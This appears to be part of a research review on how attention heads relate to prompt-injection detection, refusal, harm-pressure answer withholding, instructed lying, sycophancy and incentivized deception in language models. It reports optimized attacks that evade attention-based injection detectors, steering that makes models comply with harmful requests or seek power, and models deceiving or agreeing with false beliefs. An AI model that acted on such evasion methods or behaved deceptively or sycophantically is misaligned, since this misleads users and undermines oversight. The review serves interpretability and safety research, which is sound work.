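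Other detectors also use more of the attention pattern. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on the attention between individual tokens across all heads, and criticizes Attention Tracker for averaging this information away and relying on a threshold that is hard to generalize. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to label each token as injected or clean, so that a system can delete the injected text and continue with the task. Using more detail may make a detector more accurate, but it doesn't establish that the attention pattern causes the model to follow the injected prompt.

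Attackers can exploit this difference. When Qin and colleagues optimized 50 attacks against the breach probe, 45 succeeded on the unprotected model and 12 of those also got past BASIS. The model can therefore comply without showing the pattern that the probe detects. The same problem affected a detector that Wen and colleagues built on layer 24, where patching had the most effect. At a setting that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, an optimized attack reduced the share of injections the detector caught from 100% to 48%, while the model continued to comply.

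## Refusal: does harmful content change where the model looks?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and two studies seem to disagree about whether attention plays a part in refusal. In one, a feature linked to refusal made a model answer questions wrongly by changing where its heads attended. In the other, researchers switched refusal on and off while holding every attention pattern fixed, and this worked almost as well as when the patterns could change.

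### Wrong answers to harmful questions

Anthropic found the attention effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the 129 two-option questions mentioned earlier, which the model always answers correctly when asked plainly. If the prompt first suggests that the user will do something harmful with the answer, accuracy falls to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. The model still picks an option, so this is a way of withholding an answer rather than an open refusal. The researchers call it harm pressure, and they tested three explanations:

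- **The model no longer recognizes the correct answer.** The "correct answer" feature was less active under harm pressure, but in 93% of questions it was still more active on the correct option than on the wrong one.
- **The heads select the correct answer and a later component flips it.** The heads would then still attend more to the correct option, but often they didn't.
- **Refusal features interfere with the heads' attention.** The remaining experiments support this explanation.

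These are the answer-selection heads described earlier, which normally match "correct answer" features in the keys. Under harm pressure, a "refuse and redirect" feature also becomes active on the query side. On ordinary text, this feature is active where the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. It combines with "harm detection" features in the keys to lower the attention score, and barely interacts with the "correct answer" features. In a typical head, its interaction with the "harm detection" features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

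Attention depends only on the differences between scores, so the harm match can reduce attention to the correct option only if harm detection is stronger there than at the wrong option. Suppose the usual match adds 3 to the correct option's score, the harm match subtracts 3.2, and the wrong option scores 0. The correct option's attention weight falls from 0.95 to 0.45. If the harm match subtracted 3.2 from both options, the weight would stay at 0.95.

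Steering down the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering it down in only the queries of some middle-layer heads worked just as well, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention.

The evidence on the key side is weaker. The toy example predicts that accuracy should rise when the "harm detection" feature is added to the wrong option or suppressed on the correct one. Adding it raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it did not reliably help. The researchers suggest that several features may represent harm, and they report that the error terms also interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they don't yet understand. Anthropic describes all of this work as preliminary.

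The researchers found similar interactions when a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis, and when a user asks for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a real one. They report no steering experiments for these cases.

### Steering refusal with frozen attention

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They computed a refusal vector by averaging the residual stream over 128 harmful prompts and subtracting the average over 128 harmless ones. Adding this vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. They applied the vector at every position in the prompt and the reply, starting from one middle layer.

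To find out whether the vector works by moving attention, they generated each token of the reply as follows:

1. Run the model without steering on the prompt and the reply so far, and record every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again on the same text with steering, but replace the attention weights in every layer with the recorded ones.
3. Add the most likely next token to the reply and start again.

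They froze the heads' values in the same way. In two narrower tests, they removed only the vector's direct effect, by subtracting it from the inputs to the value matrices or to the MLPs. The table shows how much less often steering succeeded, in percentage points averaged over the three models:

| What they blocked | Refusing harmless requests | Complying with harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
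| Changes in attention patterns | 6 | 11 | 8.8 |
| All changes in values | 67 | 61 | 64 |
| Direct effect on values | 46 | 48 | 47 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 46 | 44 | 45 |

Freezing attention reduced steering's effect by about 10% on average. The largest reduction was 18%, for making Llama comply with harmful requests.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the steering. Of the 1,000 most important connections in Llama, 5.7% led to queries and 1.8% to keys, compared with 31.9% to values and 52.8% to MLPs. If importance had been spread evenly over all the connections, 58% would have led to queries.

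Freezing the attention patterns blocks the vector's effect on attention at each step, but not the effect of the words that steering has already produced, because the recorded patterns come from a text that includes the steered reply. Once that reply begins with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", even an unsteered model may attend as it would when complying. This problem doesn't affect the first token of the reply, which often determines whether the model refuses.

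### Why a vector added everywhere needs little attention

Much of this result follows from adding the same vector s at every position. If we leave out normalization, a head's output after steering is

Σ_k weight(q, k) · W_OV (x_k + s) = Σ_k weight(q, k) · W_OV x_k + W_OV s

The last term has no attention weight in it because the weights sum to 1, so the head copies the same W_OV s wherever it attends. When Cheng and colleagues translated this term into words for one head in Gemma, the words included "prohibition" and "forbidding".

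The attention score, with M again standing for W_QK / √d_head, becomes

(x_q + s)ᵀ M (x_k + s) = x_qᵀ M x_k + x_qᵀ M s + sᵀ M x_k + sᵀ M s

The second and fourth terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. Only the third term, which comes from the change to the query, can change where the head attends. Normalization makes both results approximate, because it rescales each position differently.

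Harm pressure depends on "harm detection" being stronger in one option's keys than in the other's. A vector added equally everywhere can't directly create that difference. The frozen-attention experiment is therefore strong evidence about how this kind of steering works, but weaker evidence about how a model refuses without steering.

### Steering queries, keys and values separately

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO*, added vectors directly to the queries or values inside attention heads. They also proved what each kind of edit does to a head:

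- Adding a vector to every value adds that vector to the head's output and leaves its attention pattern unchanged.
- Adding a vector to every key has no effect, because the softmax cancels the change.
- Adding λr to the query multiplies the ratio between the weights on positions i and j by exp(λ r · (k_i − k_j) / √d_head), where k_i and k_j are the two keys.

They computed the vectors for each behavior from examples with and without it. The table shows results for truthfulness, as the percentage of correct choices or of replies that were both true and informative:

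| Model and test | No steering | Queries steered | Values steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 72.0 | 84.4 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended | 46.1 | 65.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, multiple choice | 83.5 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, open-ended | 67.5 | 75.7 | 82.7 |

Query steering did better when the model had to choose between two answers in the prompt, and value steering did better when it had to write its own answer. Torop and colleagues suggest that shifting attention helps more when the prompt already contains the right answer. Harm pressure and refusal differ in the same way, since harm pressure is a multiple-choice task and refusal is open-ended.

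The pattern has exceptions. The multiple-choice difference in Gemma is less than one point. In Llama's open-ended replies about corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), query steering promoted the behavior more than value steering did, scoring 3.29 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The study suggests another reason why refusal steering might barely move attention. Query vectors could be three to eight times stronger than value vectors before the replies began to degrade. Adding one vector to the input of the whole attention layer changed queries and values with the same strength, so the values limited how strong that vector could be. A vector in the residual stream probably has a similar problem. It may be strong enough to change behavior through the values but still too weak to shift attention much.

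### The cost of moving attention

In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) studied how query steering affects a model's other abilities. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness, corrigibility, and seeking power or wealth, but did not test refusal. For each head, they identified the smallest set of tokens that together received 80% of its attention. With strong steering towards power-seeking, the attention on these tokens fell by at least 0.1 in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generated token as one case.

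Accuracy on math word problems fell from 75.2% to 22.5%, averaged over the four behaviors. In one problem, a pizza delivery costs $15, but the steered model replied that the price was not provided. In a separate test of 100 problems, the model wrongly reported missing information in 11 when steered towards power-seeking and in none when unsteered.

One remedy is to remove the parts of the steering vector that change the keys' relative scores. When Luo and colleagues removed only the directions that accounted for 20% of the variation in the keys, most of the gain in truthfulness disappeared. They acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because a query vector can act only through the scores and would have no effect if attention stayed exactly the same. The refusal vector of Cheng and colleagues also reaches the values and MLPs directly, so it can still have an effect when attention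 is frozen.

Luo and colleagues' method, SKOP, removes only the directions that would move attention away from the important tokens, and only in the 20% of heads most at risk. Math accuracy recovered to 66.6%, while the average power-seeking score barely changed, from 2.55 to 2.51 (the unsteered model scored 1.83).

They then split the steering vector in those heads into the part that SKOP keeps and the part it removes, and applied each alone. The full vector had raised truthfulness by 8.4 points and lowered performance on other tasks by 29.1. The part that SKOP keeps raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered performance on other tasks by only 6.0. Most of the useful changes in attention are therefore separate from the harmful ones.

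### Choosing an answer and starting a refusal

The difference between the tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. In a multiple-choice question, a head has to attend to one option rather than another. The model needs a refusal signal at the current position to begin a refusal, and steering puts one there directly.

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* shows how much attention can matter to steering in a selection task. The researchers trained a linear map to steer Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, on questions about who holds a letter after eight transfers. The model answered 251 of 256 questions correctly with steering and none without it. When the researchers patched the attention patterns of 16 heads from the steered run into the unsteered run, the model answered 248 correctly. It answered none correctly when they patched the unsteered patterns into the steered run.

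This is the opposite of the refusal result, but the two experiments differ in steering method as well as task. The linear map changes each position according to what is already there, so it can make some keys differ from others in a way that one constant vector can't. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would have to use the same kind of steering for both tasks.

### Detecting harm before the steered layer

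The frozen-attention experiment also does not test the layers before the vector enters, because the steered and unsteered runs are identical there. The vector enters at layer 15 in Gemma 2 2B, and the model may already have identified a request as harmful by then.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the components that write the refusal direction in four models, including this one. In Gemma, removing the direction from the outputs of 13 components had 88% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. Five of the 13 were attention layers, the last of which was layer 11. Across the models, attention supplied most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

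*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order in 18 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the outputs of early attention layers, while later MLPs raised the probability of refusal words the most. The base models already represented harmfulness about as clearly as the tuned ones. Tuning mainly strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal and concentrated it in later layers.

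This may help explain why harm pressure had no effect on the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still answered every question correctly. The base model may have detected the harm but lacked a strong enough refusal signal to interfere with its attention.

Weng and colleagues also changed the outputs of early attention layers, which shifted the model's tendency to refuse. Restoring the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift. MLPs also played a large role in the steering experiment, but that experiment tested an added vector rather than the model's own refusal. Like Siu and colleagues, Weng's team worked with whole attention outputs, so neither study shows whether harmful content changes where heads attend or only what they copy.

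Two other studies did look at attention patterns. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) compared pairs of harmful and neutral prompts and identified "harmful detection heads" by how much their attention shifted to the words that differed. It distinguished these from "refusal heads", which write refusal signals while the model generates its reply. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied a model that can skip its reasoning step, which leaves an empty span in the prompt. On harmful requests, some heads attended strongly to this span just before the reply began. Interventions indicated that these heads support refusal and that the most influential ones are in lower layers. So harmful content does change where some heads attend, though the change alone doesn't show that it causes the refusal.

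### What counts as a refusal

The two main studies also measured success differently. For harmless requests, Cheng and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". For harmful ones, they used a classifier to detect unsafe content. Neither test checks whether the reply is accurate. A model with frozen attention might comply but get the details wrong, as the steered model did with the price of the pizza, without changing its score. The harm-pressure study does measure accuracy, because a model that attends to the wrong option gets the question wrong.

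The phrase search can also miss less direct refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed one component of the refusal direction from a late layer of Gemma 2 9B and tested the model on 20 harmful prompts. Explicit refusals fell from 100% to 75%, but in 15% of cases the model instead changed the subject or reframed the request, which a phrase search could count as compliance. This problem affects only half of Cheng and colleagues' comparison, since they used the classifier for harmful requests.

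The different measures could therefore hide some of the damage from freezing attention, but they don't explain why blocking the values or MLPs did much more damage on the same tests.

Applying the freezing procedure to harm pressure would test the attention explanation more directly. Researchers could steer down "refuse and redirect" in Claude 3.5 Haiku while holding every attention pattern at its value from the unsteered run. If the feature works through attention, accuracy should stay near 48%. If accuracy still rose to 93%, the feature would have to act mainly in some other way.

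## Lying, sycophancy and cues to deceive

Under harm pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku picks wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly. Models also do this when a prompt tells them to lie, when misleading someone would serve their goal, or when a user states a wrong belief. Each of these prompts contains a deception cue, meaning text the model has to read before it gives a false answer.

### What a cue could change

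At least one head has to attend to the cue, but it is less clear how the cue changes the heads that most affect the answer. These heads may attend to the cue and copy something like an intention to deceive. Or they may attend to the same places as in an honest run but copy different content, because earlier layers have already changed the vectors there.

A head can attend to a cue to deceive without its attention pattern being specific to deception. Suppose a head gives the last word of an instruction a weight of 0.4 whether that word is "truthfully" or "falsely". Its attention pattern is the same in both runs, so the whole difference in its output comes from the content it copies. Researchers therefore have to compare the pattern with the one from a matched honest prompt, and then change the pattern and the content separately. Patching the head's whole output can't separate them because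 it replaces the combined result of both.

### Reading an instruction to lie

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B factual questions with instructions such as "Tell a lie or deceive the user." They translated the activations at the template tokens, which are the chat-format markers between the user's message and the reply, into words. Wrong answers, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, appeared at these tokens before the reply had begun.

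They then blocked attention from the template tokens to particular words, five layers at a time, and averaged the results over 200 examples. Lying fell most when they blocked attention to the subject of the question ("Australia") around layer 10, or to words such as "lie" and "deceive" around layers 11 and 12. The last position, which produces the answer, reads from the other template tokens around layer 13. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar sequence in somewhat later layers.

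This experiment intervenes on attention and shows where the model reads the cue, but it doesn't show that any head attends differently when the model lies. Blocking attention would probably also disrupt an instruction to answer in French, because a model can't follow an instruction it can't read. Huan and colleagues found that the template tokens mattered much less when the model told the truth. However, they define truthful prompts as ones that simply ask a question, so the model may use these tokens to process any instruction about how to answer, not just an instruction to lie.

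They first looked for the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then for the head whose removal along with the first reduced it most, and so on. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate of the model's ordinary mistakes. When the model had to make up an answer about Jeff Bezos, it described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed, it described the founder of Amazon. These results locate the lying behavior in a few heads but don't explain why those heads attend where they do.

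In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured how the model represents truth at each layer by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. The directions for honest and lying prompts were nearly parallel in the early layers but almost opposite by the later ones. The model seems to retrieve the fact first and then reverse it.

Yang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of individual heads in an honest run of Llama 3.1 8B with their averages from lying runs. Replacing the outputs of a handful of middle-layer heads produced most of the change in the answer and also rotated the truth direction. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on either. They conclude that the rotation and the lying have a common cause, not that one produces the other. The rotation isn't specific to deception, since it also occurred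 when the model had to describe left and right from another person's viewpoint. Because they replaced whole outputs, the experiment identifies which heads matter but not whether those heads attend differently when the model lies.

### Heads that sycophancy and lying have in common

Sycophancy in these studies means agreeing with a user's false belief. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) tested whether the same heads are involved in sycophancy and lying. The sycophancy prompts had the form "I believe the answer to [question] is [answer]. Am I correct?", and the lying prompts asked whether a statement was true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked heads by how much their average output at the last token differed between true and false versions. In twelve open models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads for one task were also top heads for the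 other.

Pandey calls the second task "factual lying", but the model only judges a statement, so this overlap concerns recognizing a falsehood rather than telling one. In a separate test, Pandey explicitly told seven of the models to lie, and between 25% and 74% of the top heads for this task were also top heads for sycophancy.

The ranking is only a rough guide to causal importance, so Pandey also patched heads one at a time in three models. The correlation in the table compares each head's patching effect on sycophancy with its effect on factual lying:

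| Model | Correlation | Heads in the top 15 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.93 | 11 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.78 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 3 |

Even three shared heads is more than we would expect by chance in Llama, which has 1,024 heads, but the agreement is much weaker than in the two smaller models.

When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2 2B, the model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its factual accuracy hardly changed (69% to 70%). Pandey infers that these heads carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and that a sycophantic model registers the error but agrees anyway. In Qwen3-8B, though, silencing the shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points.

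Training can also change the behavior without replacing the heads. Llama 3.3 70B, an updated version of Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with false beliefs 3.5% of the time, down from 39%. The two tasks still shared 51 of their top 72 heads, down from 57. The overlap doesn't show whether the update changed where those heads attend.

Pandey inspected attention patterns in Gemma-2 2B. The top shared heads attended to the same places whether the user's belief was right or wrong. These were mostly punctuation and fixed words of the prompt, such as "Am" and "correct". Pandey concludes that the two cases differ in the content at those positions.

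This is the most direct evidence for the second account, but it is limited. Pandey reports no measurements of how similar the attention patterns were and did not intervene on them. Both prompts also state a belief, so the comparison tests whether attention depends on the belief being false, not whether it depends on the user having a belief at all. Earlier heads must also have moved the information to the punctuation, and they could work like the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose attention depends on whether a statement fits. Attention could then detect the error at an earlier step, even if the later heads always attend to the same positions.

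### From the user's opinion to the wrong answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, separated two steps that the other studies combine: taking in the user's opinion and retrieving an answer. They used three versions of each four-option question:

- **Plain:** the question has no opinion, and the model answers correctly.
- **Opinion:** the user adds a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model adopts it.
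- **Swapped labels:** there is no opinion, but the correct option and a wrong one exchange letters.

The model changes its letter in the last two versions, but when the labels are swapped it still chooses the correct option. Chen and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from the plain run into each of the other runs. In Llama 3.1 8B, this began to restore the original letter at layer 17 when the labels were swapped, but around layer 12 when the user gave an opinion. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

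Patching individual heads gave a matching result. Some heads before layer 17 mattered only when there was an opinion, while a later group mattered with or without one. Removing a few of the early "opinion heads" eliminated most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely reduced accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B, more heads carried the opinion.

Eight of the ten most important heads stayed in the top ten when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen, but only four did when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Several of the heads specific to this challenge encoded the model's original answer, which suggests they suppress it.

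Chen and colleagues describe the later heads as redirected to the wrong answer. This resembles Q-composition, in which the opinion heads would change the later heads' queries, making them attend to a different option. But Chen and colleagues patched only whole outputs, so their results locate the two steps but don't show that the later heads' attention moved.

In one version of the test, the user gives the opinion in a second message, after the model has already answered. The options come before the opinion, so the vectors there are the same with or without it. The opinion can therefore change what a later head copies from the options only by changing that head's attention weights. But the head could also copy the wrong answer directly from the user's second message, so the order of the text alone doesn't prove that heads switch from one option to another.

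In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) examined where heads in Gemma-3 4B attend after a challenge like "Are you sure?" They compared the 32 heads whose activations best predicted whether the model would give in with the 32 whose activations predicted it worst. While the model wrote its second answer, the most predictive heads attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology. The least predictive heads spread their attention more evenly over the conversation.

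This fits the first account, but heads that simply favor recent text would show the same pattern. Genadi and colleagues describe the pattern as a correlation. They also steered the outputs of selected heads, which reduced how often the model abandoned a correct answer from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. They suggest that steering works by reducing attention to the objection. But adding a vector to a head's output doesn't directly change where that head attends, so the steering results don't support this explanation.

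*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea in a baseline detector that classifies replies as sycophantic or independent using attention from the answer to the user's stated opinion. Like the detectors for injected prompts, it could work even if attention doesn't cause the sycophancy.

### The sentence where a model commits to deception

An incentive is a less direct cue to deceive than an instruction. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) put four reasoning models in five situations where deception is advantageous, including a bluffing card game and a job as an investment adviser on commission. They never told the models to deceive anyone. A program used the full state of the situation to label each action as deceptive or not. In the card game, a move is deceptive if any face-down card doesn't match the rank the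 player claims.

To find when a model settles on deception, they kept the first k sentences of its reasoning, sampled 50 continuations and calculated the share that ended in deception, p(k). A sentence counts as a deceptive commitment if

p(k) − p(k − 1) > 0.3

If 10 of the 50 continuations are deceptive before a sentence and 30 are deceptive after it, the rise is 0.4 and the sentence qualifies.

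At each of these points, Merrill and Srivastava also took an honest continuation of the same reasoning. They replaced the outputs of selected heads in the deceptive continuation with those from the honest one, and measured how much less likely the deceptive sentence became. They selected the heads using only the card game, and needed 8 to 128 of them, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's heads. The swap reduced the sentence's average probability per token by 46% to 75% in the card game and by 31% to 77% in the other situations.

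They compared this with four controls that used the same number of heads:

| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Random heads | Usually below 15%, but about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Random heads from the same layers | Similar to random heads |
| Selected heads, with outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences | Weaker than the honest swap in every model |
| Selected heads, with an average deceptive direction added | 1% to 21% in most models, but 51% in GPT-OSS-20B outside the card game |

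The controls show that the choice of heads matters and that not just any replacement produces the effect. A stricter control would use a different deceptive sentence from the same point in the reasoning, since the honest sentence also differs from the original in wording. Steering lowered the rate of deceptive outcomes in R1-Distill Qwen-7B from 63.0% to 51.9%, which is some evidence that the heads affect behavior as well as wording.

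These interventions again replace or shift outputs, so they locate the commitment in certain heads without explaining what those heads attend to. In a separate experiment, Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on where the last token of each sentence attends and how this changes from one sentence to the next. On a situation left out of training, the classifiers predicted deceptive commitments with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73, compared with at most 0.54 for classifiers that used only the words.

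Commitments to honesty were about as predictable from attention, at 0.66 to 0.71, so the shift in attention may mark either kind of decision. The classifiers also summarize attention over all heads and layers, so they don't show whether the heads from the swapping experiment attend to the incentive.

### Testing the attention explanation

Nobody appears to have published a query-key analysis of lying, either with feature pairs or with singular directions. The closest work is Anthropic's on harm pressure. Because the model in that work withholds help from a user with a harmful purpose, the result may not explain why a model obeys an instruction to lie or agrees with a false belief.

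The circuit that Chen and colleagues found would be a good place to start. A researcher could use two prompts that list the options, then state the user's opinion, and differ only in the letter the user believes is correct. That letter is D, the correct answer, in one prompt and B, a wrong answer, in the other. The model should agree with the user in both.

The test would begin by swapping the later heads' patterns and values separately, in both directions, as in the test proposed for conflicting instructions. The options come before the opinion, so their values are already the same in both runs. If swapping the values changed the answer, the later heads would be copying it from the opinion or from text after it. If swapping the patterns changed it, two further steps could show why the heads attended where they did:

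1. Replace only what the opinion heads contribute to the later heads' queries. If attention moves from option B to option D, the opinion acts through those queries.
2. Split the later heads' attention scores into feature pairs, then suppress the most important query-side features in those heads alone. If attention leaves option B and the answer changes, the features help explain why the heads attended there.

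To test an instruction to lie, one prompt could end in "truthfully" and the other in "falsely". If swapping the values at that word between the two runs changed the answer but swapping the attention patterns did not, the heads would be attending to the same place in both runs and copying a different instruction from it.
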